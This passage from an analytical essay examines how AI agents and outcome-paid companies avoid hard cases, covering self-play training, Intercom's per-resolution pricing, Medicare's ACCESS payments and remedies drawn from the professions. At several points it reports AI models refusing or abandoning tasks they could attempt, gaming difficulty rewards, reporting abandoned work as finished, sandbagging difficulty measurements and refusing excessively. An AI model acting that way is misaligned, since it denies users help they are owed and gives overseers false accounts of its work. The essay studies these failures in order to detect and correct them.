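Li and colleagues propose R-Quest, a system in which the solver can reject a question as invalid. Before self-play, the solver learns from labelled examples, with a penalty for rejecting valid questions. During self-play, the proposer loses points if more than half of the solver's responses reject its question, and gets no points if a frozen copy of the base model classifies the question as a repeat. In every round from the fourth to the tenth, at least 94.5 percent of the proposer's questions were valid. The solver's maths average reached 51.9 percent in the tenth round. When the researchers removed the validity check but kept the repetition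 check, performance again collapsed in the later rounds.

However, a solver that can reject invalid questions may also reject valid ones that are hard. On 297 held-out questions, the solver from the tenth round correctly rejected 86.4 percent of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that figure and the share of valid questions it accepted, was 72.9 percent, so it must have wrongly rejected about 40 percent of the valid questions. These figures come from one response per question, whereas R-Quest takes a vote of nine responses during training, so the error rate in training may differ.

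If the solver mostly rejects valid questions that it can't solve, the proposer will lose points for writing them and learn to write easier ones, even though the reward for difficulty gives no points for trivial questions. Forcing the solver to attempt the valid questions it had rejected would show whether they were the hard ones. The solver's test scores were still at their highest in the tenth round, so any drift towards easier questions had not yet done visible harm.

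## Companies paid by outcome for work done with AI

A company that sells AI work by outcome is paid when the work meets a contract's definition of success. The payment goes to the company, whereas in self-play developers write a reward that training applies to the model. The company may respond by training its system differently, but it can also keep the same system and change which cases reach it, through its advertising, its admission rules or its choice of when a person takes over.

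Some of these contracts are public, so anyone can work out which cases they make unattractive. One sets the price of an AI customer service agent, and another sets what Medicare pays for chronic care that relies on technology.

### Ninety-nine cents per resolved conversation

The software company Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from its clients' customers. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to its charges, lists a price of $0.99 per resolution, with at most one charge per conversation. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer asks for no more help after Fin's last answer, whether they confirm that the problem is solved or just stop replying. Intercom counts 24 hours of silence after an answer as an "assumed resolution".

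A customer's silence is weak evidence that the AI solved the problem, because customers who gave up or phoned instead also have little reason to write back. An earlier version of Fin's rules cancelled the charge if the customer returned to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This protected clients from paying for unsolved problems when the customer persisted, but as worded it didn't cover customers who opened a new conversation or never came back.

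When a customer doesn't reply to Fin's last message, Intercom charges 99 cents if that message was an answer, even a wrong one, but nothing if it was a clarifying question. Not charging for the question is reasonable, since nobody has answered the customer yet, but it makes answering more profitable than asking whenever the customer might leave. Composer had the opposite incentive, because asking a question protected it from the penalty for a bad edit.

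### Keeping a hard conversation or passing it on

An older guide, Sher's *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, lists a charge only for resolutions. Intercom now has four billable outcomes, including a "Procedure handoff". A Procedure is a series of steps that the client sets up, such as collecting an order number and a photo of the damage. If the client designed it to end with a person taking over, Intercom earns the full $0.99 when Fin completes it. Ordinary escalations, in which Fin gives up or the customer insists on a person, aren't among the four, so they presumably earn Intercom nothing.

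Suppose that continuing a hard conversation would cost Intercom $k$ dollars in computing. Let $r$ be the chance that Fin solves the problem, and $s$ the chance that a customer with an unsolved problem goes quiet and never returns. Continuing is then more profitable than an unpaid hand-off if

$$0.99\,\big[r + (1-r)s\big] > k$$

In an invented example, Fin has a 5 percent chance of solving a case, and continuing costs 10 cents. If every dissatisfied customer complained, continuing would bring in 5 cents on average, so Intercom would do better to pass the case on at once. If 30 percent of dissatisfied customers left without complaining, continuing would bring in 33 cents, of which 28 would come from people Fin hadn't helped. Keeping the case would become profitable once about 5 percent of dissatisfied customers left without complaining.

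Handing a case to a person early often helps the customer. If the person would handle it better, the hand-off is a justified refusal and saves the customer time. It would be hard-case avoidance if Fin could have helped and the customer waited days for a person who did no better. The opposite fault is holding on to a customer who then gives up, which a client would find harder to notice because it appears on the bill as a success.

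Intercom explains its wider definition by saying a hand-off with context can be the right outcome for the client. Paying for such hand-offs removes the reason to hold on to hopeless cases, but it makes passing on an easy case as profitable as resolving it. If an easy case has a 90 percent chance of a billable resolution, Fin brings in 89 cents on average by attempting it and 99 cents by completing a Procedure that ends with a hand-off to a person. The client can limit this because it decides which Procedures end in a hand-off, and it has a reason to do so because it pays the staff who take over.

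Intercom can charge a client $0.99 when Fin screens a potential buyer for the client's sales team and "disqualifies" them for not meeting the client's criteria. It can also charge for accepting a suitable buyer. If the two fees are equal, Intercom gains nothing by rejecting more people. But buyers rejected by mistake are unlikely to complain, so the client may not learn of these errors.

A price list can't show how Fin behaves. To find out how many assumed resolutions are real, a client could ask a random sample of silent customers whether they got what they needed. It could also compare conversations from before and after Intercom began charging for hand-offs. If Fin handed off more of the kinds of problems it used to resolve, that would suggest the fee had an effect, provided the client hadn't changed its own Procedures in the meantime.

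### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays

On 5 July 2026 Medicare began a ten-year test of paying for outcomes, called the ACCESS model ("model" here means a payment scheme, not an AI system). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the rules in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Participants are clinics and digital health companies that enrol in Medicare and appoint a physician as medical director. They may treat patients through video visits, connected devices, apps or AI-assisted care. CMS notes that sellers of AI services increasingly charge by outcome, because serving one more customer costs them little, so they can afford to risk not being paid.

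The scheme has four tracks, each covering a group of related conditions. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the following annual amounts per patient, which apply through 2027.

| Track | Initial period | Follow-on period |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, chronic kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
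| Chronic muscle, bone or joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80 percent of each amount and the patient owes the rest. A participant may waive the patient's share only if it does so for everyone in the track, so it can't offer free care just to the patients most likely to succeed.

For a patient in the $420 track, Medicare's share is $336. CMS pays half of that at $28 a month for six months and withholds the other $168 until after the patient's year of care. The amount it then releases depends on the results of all the participant's patients whose year ended in the same six-month window.

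A patient counts as a success only by meeting every target that applies. For blood pressure, the target is a final systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) below 130 or a drop of 15 points. The attainment rate is the share of patients who succeed. If it is at least 50 percent, CMS pays the participant in full. Below that, CMS divides the rate by 50 percent and pays that fraction of the full amount, but never less than half. A participant with a 40 percent rate therefore receives 80 percent of its full payment, and one with a 20 percent rate receives 50 percent.

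### One hundred easy patients and 100 hard ones

Suppose a participant could enrol two groups of 100 people in the $420 track. In the easy group, 70 people would meet all their targets, compared with 30 in the hard group. If everyone stays for the year and no other deduction applies, Medicare would pay the following amounts.

| Patients | Attainment rate | Share of full payment | Medicare's payment |
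|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 70% | 100% | $33,600 |
| 100 hard | 30% | 60% | $20,160 |
| All 200 | 50% | 100% | $67,200 |

A participant loses $13,440 if it treats only the hard group but nothing if it treats both groups, because the easy group's extra successes bring the overall rate up to exactly 50 percent. The incentive to avoid a hard patient therefore depends on who else the participant treats.

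With $n$ patients, $m$ successes and a Medicare share of $A$ dollars per patient, the total payment is

$$A\,n \times \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0.5,\ \frac{m/n}{0.5}\right)\right)$$

Above a 50 percent rate this comes to $336 per patient, whether or not that patient succeeds. Between 25 and 50 percent it comes to $672 per success, so a patient who fails adds nothing. Below 25 percent it comes to $168 per patient, regardless of the result. Adding a patient never lowers the total, so the formula doesn't penalise failure as an average success rate or a minus score does. A participant gains by turning someone away only if treating that person would cost more than it adds to the payment.

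Suppose care costs $150 for each easy patient and $250 for each hard one. Adding the hard group to the easy one then brings in another $33,600 and costs $25,000, so the participant gains $8,600. CMS says in *How does the ACCESS payment approach differ from traditional Medicare fee-for-service?* that the threshold will increase with each year of participation. At a threshold of 60 percent, the payment for all 200 patients would fall to $56,000. The hard group would then add only $22,400, which is less than its cost, so the participant would do better financially without it.

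Neither figure measures the value added by the care. If 60 of the easy patients and 5 of the hard ones would have met their targets anyway, the care produced 10 extra successes in the easy group and 25 in the hard group. If the groups were treated separately, treating the easy group would still earn more, even though the care added less value there.

Cheap software could make hard patients more or less attractive. CMS defends its flat payments partly by arguing that technology keeps the cost of each extra activity low. If an extra patient costs $50 a year, a participant well above the threshold makes money on almost anyone. A participant below 25 percent does too. It could enrol many people, do little for them and keep half the payment until CMS removed it for poor results. But if hard patients need a clinician's time, they are less attractive, because $336 doesn't pay for much of it.

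### Targets set against each patient's starting point

CMS argues that measuring improvement from each patient's own baseline, instead of using a fixed target, reduces the incentive to avoid patients whose condition is poorly controlled at the start. Someone whose systolic blood pressure starts at 160 has to reach 145, not 130. Severe cases may be easier on some measures. The depression questionnaire requires a 5-point drop, which is half the score of a patient who starts at 10 but only a quarter of the score of a patient who starts at 20.

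The baseline helps less with patients who have several conditions, because each condition can add a target. In the $420 track, all patients have targets for blood pressure and weight. Those with diabetes also have one for blood sugar, and those with artery disease or abnormal cholesterol have one for cholesterol. If a patient has an 80 percent chance of meeting each target, independently of the others, the chance of meeting two is 64 percent and the chance of meeting four is 41 percent. A participant would earn the full $336 per patient if all its patients had two targets, but about $275 if they all had four, even though it would be managing more conditions.

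A baseline can also be high by chance. Blood pressure varies from week to week, so people who enrol after unusually high readings tend to have lower ones later, even without treatment. CMS requires each value to be an average of at least three readings, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Under a second deduction, CMS can cut the payment by up to a quarter if more than 10 percent of a participant's patients receive certain overlapping services elsewhere, such as a new physiotherapy assessment for the same back pain. CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions. A participant with good clinical results therefore has a reason to prefer patients who are unlikely to seek other care.

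### Who gets in

CMS itself excludes some of the hardest patients. Its request for applications bars people with severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease or moderate to severe dementia from the heart, kidney and metabolic tracks. Every track excludes frail people aged 81 or over. Many of these exclusions are probably justified, since remote care may be unsafe for such patients. The exclusions apply to every participant.

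Participants can also propose their own exclusions. On the application form, they give a reason based on patient safety in up to 500 characters. CMS must approve each exclusion, and participants can't exclude a whole condition from a track. They must treat every condition in the track that a patient has, so they can't treat someone's high blood pressure but decline to treat their obesity.

The request for applications does not expressly require participants to accept every eligible person who wants to enrol, although the agreement they sign with CMS may. Under the request, a participant that offers follow-on care may turn away an existing patient only for a few reasons, such as that the patient has moved out of the area or lost contact. But a participant may choose not to offer follow-on care, as long as it refers patients elsewhere.

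Participants may not need to refuse anyone to get easier patients, because enrolment is voluntary and they are allowed to advertise directly to people who might be eligible. A company that advertises mainly to people who already own a fitness tracker would probably attract healthier and more motivated patients. Wider publicity weakens this kind of selection. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a November notice from an association of independent pharmacists, reports that CMS has been writing to Medicare patients about the scheme, so participants aren't the only ones recruiting.

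The two payment rates also discourage participants from enrolling mostly people who are already well, because a patient who meets every target at the start normally brings only the lower follow-on rate. The request for applications makes an exception in the first two tracks, where a patient referred by another clinician earns the participant the full initial rate even if all the measures are on target. A referred patient with well-controlled diabetes would bring $420 instead of $210, and the participant would only have to keep it that way.

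### Who stays and who counts

After enrolment, a participant can't drop a patient for doing badly. CMS allows removal only in limited circumstances, such as a move, lost contact despite real efforts to reach the patient, or the end of Medicare eligibility. Patients may leave after 90 days, but those who leave by choice or stop responding still count in the attainment rate, and they count as failures unless their results meet the targets. Because a missing result lowers the participant's score, this rule avoids the mistake Cursor made when it discarded broken tool calls.

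Patients who move out of the area or become ineligible don't count. This is usually fair to participants, but it gives them a reason to look harder for signs of ineligibility in patients who are failing than in those who are succeeding.

A participant must also submit a patient's baseline measurements within 60 days, or CMS cancels the enrolment, which presumably removes the patient from the attainment rate. In principle, a participant could treat the 60 days as a trial and let the deadline pass for unpromising patients. But CMS would see the missing baselines, and unusual patterns can trigger an audit.

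The easiest way to avoid hard patients may be to keep them enrolled and do little for them. Medicare pays a participant nothing more for further successes once half of its patients are on track to succeed. CMS requires active care and regular measurements throughout the year, but it says that engagement "may include periodic check-ins" and sets no minimum intensity beyond what is clinically appropriate. A participant could focus its clinicians' time on the most promising half of its patients and have an app send reminders to the rest.

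CMS plans a public directory of each participant's outcomes, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which gives participants a further reason to help patients beyond the threshold. CMS does not adjust payment in this way. Apart from the difference between the initial and follow-on rates, the only extra payment for a patient's circumstances is $15 for rural patients in the first two tracks, to cover the cost of supplying devices. A participant with sicker patients could therefore show good results in the directory and still lose money.

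### A control group that misses the people nobody enrols

CMS plans to randomise patients who try to enrol in an ACCESS track. In the first year, it will assign about one in ten of them to a control group, who keep their usual Medicare care but can't join that track for 12 months. Comparing the groups should show how much ACCESS helped people who tried to enrol, beyond any improvements that would have happened anyway.

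The control group is less useful for detecting hard-case avoidance. A participant learns which group a person is in when it checks the person's eligibility with CMS, and both groups include only people whom participants chose to check. If a company never approaches people with four conditions, those people will be missing from both groups. The comparison could then show a large benefit even if the patients who stood to gain most were left out.

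CMS could also look for participants that check many people and enrol only the healthier ones, because its eligibility system receives a query for each person a participant considers. It has claims for everyone in Original Medicare, including people who haven't enrolled with a participant, so it could compare a participant's patients with eligible people living nearby, much as Dranove and colleagues used heart-attack patients to detect selection by surgeons.

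### Expansion before the first results

The scheme is growing quickly. It has 160 participating organisations, according to AMAC's *CMS Expands Medicare Options for Heart Failure, Substance Use Disorder*, a summary of CMS's September 2026 announcement. In spring 2027, CMS will add tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorders and tobacco cessation, according to Vaidya's *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (2026). It will also lengthen the payment period for muscle, bone and joint conditions.

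These changes could bring in people the present rules exclude, such as some with severe heart failure. The changes could also give companies more reason to select patients who are likely to do well, depending on the targets. Relapse is common in addiction, so a participating company that has to show success at the end of a year would have reason to prefer people with stable homes and short histories of drug use.

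CMS decided on the expansion before it could have any final results. For pain, depression and anxiety, participants may report final measures up to 180 days before the end of a patient's year, so the first could arrive in early January 2027. For the other two tracks, the first could arrive in April 2027 at the earliest. CMS adjusts payments only after a patient's full year, so it can't make any adjustments before July 2027.

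TechTarget's *Will ACCESS move the needle on tech-enabled chronic care?* describes digital health executives as largely optimistic but warns of gaps that could make the scheme unsustainable. *Assessing ACCESS*, an analysis by the health policy consultancy McDermott+, reports concern about financial risk and about payments that don't rise with the severity of a patient's illness. Participants who can't earn more for costlier patients can protect their margins by enrolling fewer of them.

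### From a company's revenue to its software

A company's incentives affect its AI system only if something connects the two, most directly training. If a company rewarded a customer-service agent for each assumed resolution, the agent could learn to write answers that make people stop replying. The company could also favour such answers by keeping whichever version earns the most, as in Krueger and colleagues' selection experiments, or by giving the agent a hidden instruction, as Jiang and colleagues did.

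A company can keep hard cases from its AI agent by restricting advertising, setting a strict eligibility filter or routing difficult customers to a queue before the agent sees them. The agent's record would then look as good as if it had chosen the easy cases itself, even if it had done nothing to avoid hard ones. Retraining it wouldn't help anyone the company had kept out.

In ACCESS, the company with the incentive may not have built the software. Jones Day's *ACCESS Granted* (2026) notes that technology firms not enrolled in Medicare can work with participants that are. If a participant pays its software supplier a flat fee per patient, the supplier may want as many patients as possible, easy or hard, while the participant bears the cost of missed targets. If they share the outcome payment, the supplier, like the participant, has a reason to prefer patients who will meet the targets.

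It isn't known how far participants use AI agents to recruit, sort or treat patients. CMS's administrator, Mehmet Oz, promotes the scheme as a way to give patients access to "AI-enabled technologies", and the application form asks companies to describe their technology, including any medical devices that use AI. The request for applications also mentions tools that sort patients by risk, which clinicians normally use to find people who need more help. A company could use the same ranking to decide whom not to recruit, though none of this shows that any participant does.

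A related Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pilot may provide better evidence on treatment software. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, manufacturers may supply certain digital devices to participants before the FDA has authorised them, if they agree to collect data on how the devices perform. Those data will cover only the patients who use the devices. To detect avoidance by a recruiting or sorting tool, an auditor would need its scores for everyone it considered, including people the company never contacted. The scores could show that the tool ranked people last if they were unlikely to meet the outcome target, but the auditor would need its training records and instructions to learn whether it had learned to do this from outcome pay or been instructed to.

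## Which remedies from the human professions carry over to AI

An auditor with complete records could detect hard-case avoidance, but someone would still have to stop it. Regulators and employers have tried to stop it among human professionals by adjusting performance scores for case difficulty, requiring professionals to accept cases, and threatening the standing of those who misbehave. Each method relies on something about people or their institutions that an AI system may lack.

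### Correcting the score for difficulty

Risk adjustment compares each result with the result expected for a case of that difficulty, as New York and Pennsylvania did for surgeons. It works only if the scorer knows roughly as much about the difficulty of the cases as whoever chooses them.

In the 100-case example, suppose the scorer subtracts the agent's own success rate from each result, 0.9 for an easy case and 0.4 for a hard one. The agent's expected total is then zero whether it takes all 100 cases or only the 60 easy ones, so it no longer gains by turning hard cases away.

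Now suppose the agent can see that 20 of the 40 hard cases are moderate, with a 60 percent chance of success, and the other 20 are severe, with a 20 percent chance. The scorer can't tell them apart, so it subtracts the average success rate, 0.4, from each result. A moderate case then earns 0.2 points on average and a severe one loses 0.2. By turning away the severe cases, the agent raises its expected total from 0, which is average, to 4. If severe cases succeed 2 percent of the time without help, turning them away means 3.6 fewer successes on average.

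The scorer can make this much harder to exploit by subtracting the success rate *without* help, which is 0.8 for easy cases and 0.05 for hard ones. A severe case then earns 0.15 points on average, so the agent gains by taking it. Let $p$ be the chance of success with help, $q$ the chance without it, and $\hat q$ the scorer's estimate of $q$. The expected score is

$$p - \hat q = (p - q) - (\hat q - q)$$

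A case is worth taking if its added value, $p - q$, is larger than the amount by which the scorer overestimates $q$, where $p$ is the chance of success with help and $q$ the chance without it. Mistakes in estimating $q$ therefore still matter where help adds little. Suppose an easy case has a 75 percent chance of success with help and a 60 percent chance without. If the scorer estimates the chance without help at 80 percent, the case scores −0.05, although the help adds 0.15.

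Professions rarely collect the information a scorer needs about what happens to people who get no help. A randomised control group like the one in Medicare's ACCESS scheme can provide it, at least for people whom participants try to enrol.

Developers can measure the other quantity, the chance of success with help, far better than hospitals can, because they can run an agent on the same software bug 100 times, while a surgeon operates on a patient once. If the agent succeeds 40 times, its true chance of success is probably between 30 and 50 percent. But an agent that benefits from a low baseline could fail these runs on purpose. Measuring difficulty with a different model avoids this problem, but a bug that is hard for one model may be easy for another, and the agent would then know something about its own weaknesses that the scorer didn't. Barkan and colleagues found that models in 2025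 had limited ability to predict which tasks they would solve, so this advantage may have been small then.

Risk adjustment, which accounts for how hard each case was when comparing results, carries over in part. On code and maths tasks, developers can repeat a case, so it should work better for AI than it did for surgeons. It should work no better when a patient or customer comes only once.

### Assigning cases at random

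Many courts assign cases to judges at random, which stops judges from choosing easy ones. This works only if someone has the power to assign cases and judges cannot quietly drop them afterwards.

Developers have this power during training, when they draw a model's prompts from a fixed distribution. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping applies a similar idea to systems that can influence their own users. In a job market, assigning every case at random would be wasteful because many cases would go to agents that are bad at them, but randomly assigning a small share is enough to reveal selection.

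Suppose a platform assigns an agent 100 jobs at random and lets it choose the rest. The agent succeeds in 90 percent of the jobs it chose and 70 percent of the assigned ones. Chance could move the second figure by about 9 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain a gap of 20. If the platform bases pay only on the assigned jobs, the agent gains nothing by choosing easy jobs for the rest. An assigned job that the agent drops must count as a failure, and the agent must not be able to recognise assigned jobs, or it could save its effort for them.

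Random assignment carries over to AI, and for work such as coding it has fewer drawbacks than it does with people. Among human professionals, it sometimes gives a client the wrong specialist. A copy of a coding agent can instead attempt the assigned job in the background while a better-suited system does the work for the client. The test uses computing time, but nobody gets worse help.

### Paying more for hard cases

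Another remedy is to pay professionals enough for hard cases that they want to take them. In the 100-case example with a penalty of one point per failure, awarding 1.5 points for a hard success raises the expected value of attempting a hard case to zero. If time is scarce and hard cases take three hours instead of one, a hard success must earn 6.75 points to match the 0.9 points an hour the agent earns from easy cases.

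An agent that passed off an easy case as hard would then earn about 6.1 points in an hour instead of 0.9. The extra points therefore work only if someone other than the agent decides which cases are hard. Medicare pays private insurers more for patients with more recorded diagnoses. Geruso and Layton's *Upcoding* (2020) estimates that these insurers' patients had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare.

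In a close parallel from self-play, R-Zero rewarded its proposer for writing difficult questions, and the proposer ended up writing mostly invalid ones that the scoring rule wrongly rated as hard.

Developers can raise the reward for hard cases without asking the agent to label them. Partial credit rewards the first steps of a long job, and Hashimoto and colleagues' method of training for the worst-served group gives extra weight to examples with high losses. Neither method measures how much difference the agent's help makes, so both can direct effort towards cases that nobody could help much. Extra pay for hard cases partly carries over to AI, provided an independent check sets the difficulty.

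### Replaying a refusal

When an AI agent refuses a task, a developer can test how it would have done by saving the state of the system at the moment of refusal, removing the option to decline, and running a copy in isolation. Nobody can do this with a surgeon who turned away a patient. The method extends the forced-answer test for trivia questions to longer tasks.

Suppose an agent declines 200 of 1,000 jobs, and the developer makes it attempt a random 50 of them. If 20 succeed, the agent could probably have completed between about 50 and 110 of the jobs it declined. Whether it should have attempted them depends on how much harm the failures do. If a failure does half as much harm as a success does good, the 50 attempts do more good than harm. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the attempts do more harm than good, so declining was the better policy on average.

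The test works well for code run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect anyone else. It works less well for conversations, because the developer would have to simulate the customer, and it doesn't work for physical treatments.

Replaying refusals also requires a complete list of them, which the agent's reports won't provide. Composer's broken tool calls would not have appeared in a list of refusals, and Qwen described abandoned repairs as working software in its final messages. The system around the model should log every case that arrives and how it ended, including cases that end in a question, a hand-off, an error or no response. Developers should be careful about rewarding agents for the resulting coverage figure (the share of cases attempted), because an agent could raise it by starting every case and giving up after one step.

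### The cab-rank rule and the emergency room

Some professions impose a duty to accept cases. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, does so through the cab-rank rule (rule C29 of its Handbook). A self-employed barrister must take any case from a solicitor that suits the barrister's experience and field, whoever the client is and whatever the barrister thinks of the client's cause. Rule C30 lists the main exceptions. A barrister may refuse if the work would mean cancelling an existing commitment or if nobody has offered a proper fee, and must refuse work beyond his or her competence.

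The Handbook's guidance also lets barristers refuse to work for a conditional fee, which is payable only if the client wins. Because the duty doesn't require barristers to accept work on those terms, it offers little direct evidence about how to control people who are paid by results.

A barrister who wants to avoid a case can claim to be busy or ask for a high fee, and outsiders will struggle to prove the real reason. A 2013 report by John Flood and Morten Hviid for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the profession's regulators, found little sign that the cab-rank rule, which restricts barristers from turning down cases, was enforced. It also questioned whether the rule served a purpose. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, rejected the report's conclusions.

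The US Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 requires hospitals that participate in Medicare and have an emergency department to examine anyone who comes in and asks for treatment, regardless of ability to pay, and to stabilise anyone with an emergency condition. A hospital may transfer an unstable patient if the patient asks in writing or a doctor certifies that the benefits outweigh the risks. But the receiving hospital must have room and agree to take the patient, and the first hospital must send the medical records.

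Hospitals have broken this law too. Zuabi, Weiss and Langdorf (2016) counted 192 settlements with hospitals and doctors between 2002 and 2015, 30 of them over patients turned away because of insurance or money. Settlements are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because many patients who are turned away never complain.

### Taking away the option to decline

A regulator has to catch a barrister who refuses a case, but a developer can make refusal impossible by accepting only attempts as output. Forcing an attempt tends to produce confident errors. When Wei and colleagues scored "I don't know" as harshly as a wrong answer, Qwen almost stopped abstaining and got most of the MuSiQue questions wrong.

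OpenAI's comparison of its own models with Anthropic's supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's Claude models refused as many as 70 percent of the questions in some tests for false statements, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements. The Claude models' accuracy was still low on the questions they chose to answer, so they did not reliably refuse the questions they would get wrong. These models date from 2025 and differ in many ways besides their willingness to refuse, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Wei's experiment. Forcing an agent to attempt a task with real effects, such as changing a live database, can also do irreversible damage.

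Agents must therefore still be able to refuse tasks for good reason, which raises the same difficulty as the cab-rank rule. An agent avoiding a hard case will cite lack of competence, and its chance of success on such a case is by definition low. This claim is almost impossible to check when a barrister makes it, but a developer can check it for an AI system by replaying a sample of refusals.

The emergency law is the better model for AI because it specifies what a professional must do before refusing a case or handing it off. A coding agent could be required to reproduce the bug, save any useful work and report what blocked it before declining. A hand-off could count as complete only when a person or another system had accepted the case and a record of the work so far. This would stop an agent from clearing its list by sending hard cases to a queue that nobody reads.

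Che and colleagues' method goes further for questions with short answers. The model always answers and reports its confidence, so it never decides whether to decline. The duty to accept work carries over to AI in part. Enforcement is stronger than in the human professions, but it is also more likely to be too rigid.

### Licences, discipline and reputation

Doctors who might lose their licence can foresee the loss and change their behaviour to prevent it. The prospect of discipline or a damaged reputation works in a similar way. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model after each batch of episodes according to the rewards, even if nothing in the model represented those rewards in advance. If developers threaten to withdraw a model but the threat never appears in a prompt or affects a reward, it can't change what the model does.

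A statement about consequences can also change a model's behaviour when there are no consequences. Qwen began far more repairs when a note promised partial credit, though it received none. Jiang and colleagues' customer assistants pushed the company's option more often when the instruction offered them 100 imaginary points. Neither experiment included a threat of discipline. Developers could easily test such a threat in a prompt, but the threat might lead a model to hide its refusals instead of reducing them.

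The nearest counterpart to discipline is retraining, which reaches further than a disciplinary hearing because it changes every future copy of the model. It can also backfire. Williams and colleagues' filter stopped a model from making false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Penalising open refusals while missing quiet ones would similarly push a model towards quiet refusals.

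Reputation is a poor remedy even with people, because the surgeons' report cards worked through reputation and encouraged surgeons to avoid hard cases. An AI agent's public record has the same flaw, as the reputation formula in the simulated job market showed. A company can also leave an agent's old record behind by releasing a new version under a new name.

Publishing an agent's coverage (the share of offered cases it accepts) beside its success rate would help. In the 100-case example, one agent would show 70 percent success and 100 percent coverage, while the other would show 90 percent success and 60 percent coverage. Multiplying the two figures gives 70 and 54 successes per 100 cases offered, which reverses the ranking by success rate. But this requires an outsider to count the cases offered, and it doesn't measure added value. Licences, discipline and reputation need substitutes to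 affect the model's behaviour and not only its maker's.

### Professional conscience in writing

Some professionals take hard cases because they think they should, even when nobody is watching. Developers try to produce something comparable by writing a document about how a model should behave and training the model on it. They can do this without settling whether a model has a conscience, since only the training's effect on behaviour matters for hard-case avoidance.

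Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, if Claude helps with a task, it should do so as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic rules out "deceptively sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is Claude's best. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about not helping. Even when a company that deploys Claude restricts what it does, Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

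The document also lists forms of excessive caution that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid, including refusing a reasonable request by citing unlikely harms, quietly delivering a watered-down version of a task, and asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. Cursor found the last of these faults in Composer.

Defensive referral is a familiar way for human professionals to avoid hard cases. Anthropic worries that if it taught Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might come to care more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. Anthropic's current understanding is that narrow habits can spread in this way, but Claude's constitution includes no experiment on this example.

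OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between them. OpenAI has since come closer to addressing concealed failure. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*. An earlier section, "No other objectives", added in September 2025, would on its face rule out protecting a score at the user's expense. OpenAI also changed the recommended style of refusal to "safe completion", which it expected to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

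OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions commitments that apply to the company itself, covering training intent and deployment. They include a promise never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This kind of commitment could in principle cover hidden instructions to steer away difficult customers, but only in products that OpenAI runs.

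Both companies put more weight on openness than on accepting every hard task. This is sensible because a user who knows that a model has declined can ask someone else. But a model could follow the rules on openness and still decline too much. Anthropic's list of overcautious behaviors discourages this but doesn't specify how likely failure must be before declining is right.

### How closely models follow the norms

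OpenAI tested how well six of its models follow the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 specific requirements (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded each response five times on a seven-point scale, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, o3 80 percent, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. On the part of the Model Spec about doing the best work, GPT-5 Thinking scored almost 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe caution that the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise, and that the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading and might have favoured its own style, though the researchers checked the grading instructions against human labels.

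These figures provide little evidence about hard-case avoidance. The test has fewer than three prompts per requirement, uses simple everyday requests and leaves out agentic work, where abandoned repairs and false completion reports occur. It also came out five months before OpenAI added the section on capabilities and limits.

In a discussion of deception, OpenAI writes that the most common deceptive failures it sees include a model pretending to have completed a task. The company trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task is impossibly large or poorly specified, and it describes the results as improved but imperfect. This training has to strike the same balance as Cursor's fix for Composer, because a model rewarded for admitting limits can learn to admit them too soon.

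Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not live up to its constitution and promises to report departures, for example in its system cards. The card for Claude Mythos Preview did this by describing employees' reports of the model giving up on tasks. Professional conscience carries over in part, as a written standard. Training can move a model towards that standard, and outsiders can test the model against it.

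### Making the company answer for its model

Companies can foresee losses, so remedies based on standing make more sense when they target the developer or the firm that deploys the model. The simplest is liability, but ordinary liability could make avoidance worse. Common-law courts seldom hold anyone liable for declining to help a stranger, so a company may have to pay damages for a harmful answer but would seldom have to pay for a refusal. It would then have the same incentive to avoid hard cases as a model that loses points for wrong answers and gets zero for "I don't know".

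A contract can correct this imbalance by making low coverage cost the supplier money. A client could require the supplier to attempt a minimum share of randomly sampled cases and to pay compensation if it falls short. Refusals that a reviewer finds justified would not count against the supplier.

Developers can also withdraw a model, sometimes quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Withdrawal is like suspending a professional, except that it removes every copy of the model at once. Users who depended on the model lose its help in the meantime, even with easy cases. Monitoring for flagged content also won't catch a model that does too little, so developers must track which cases the model handles as well.

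### Audits and the laws behind them

An outside auditor of refusals would start from the complete log, replay a random sample and find out what happened to the users. The auditor would need to see both the cases the model declined and those the company filtered out before they reached the model. Recent American laws create auditors of AI systems but give them a different job.

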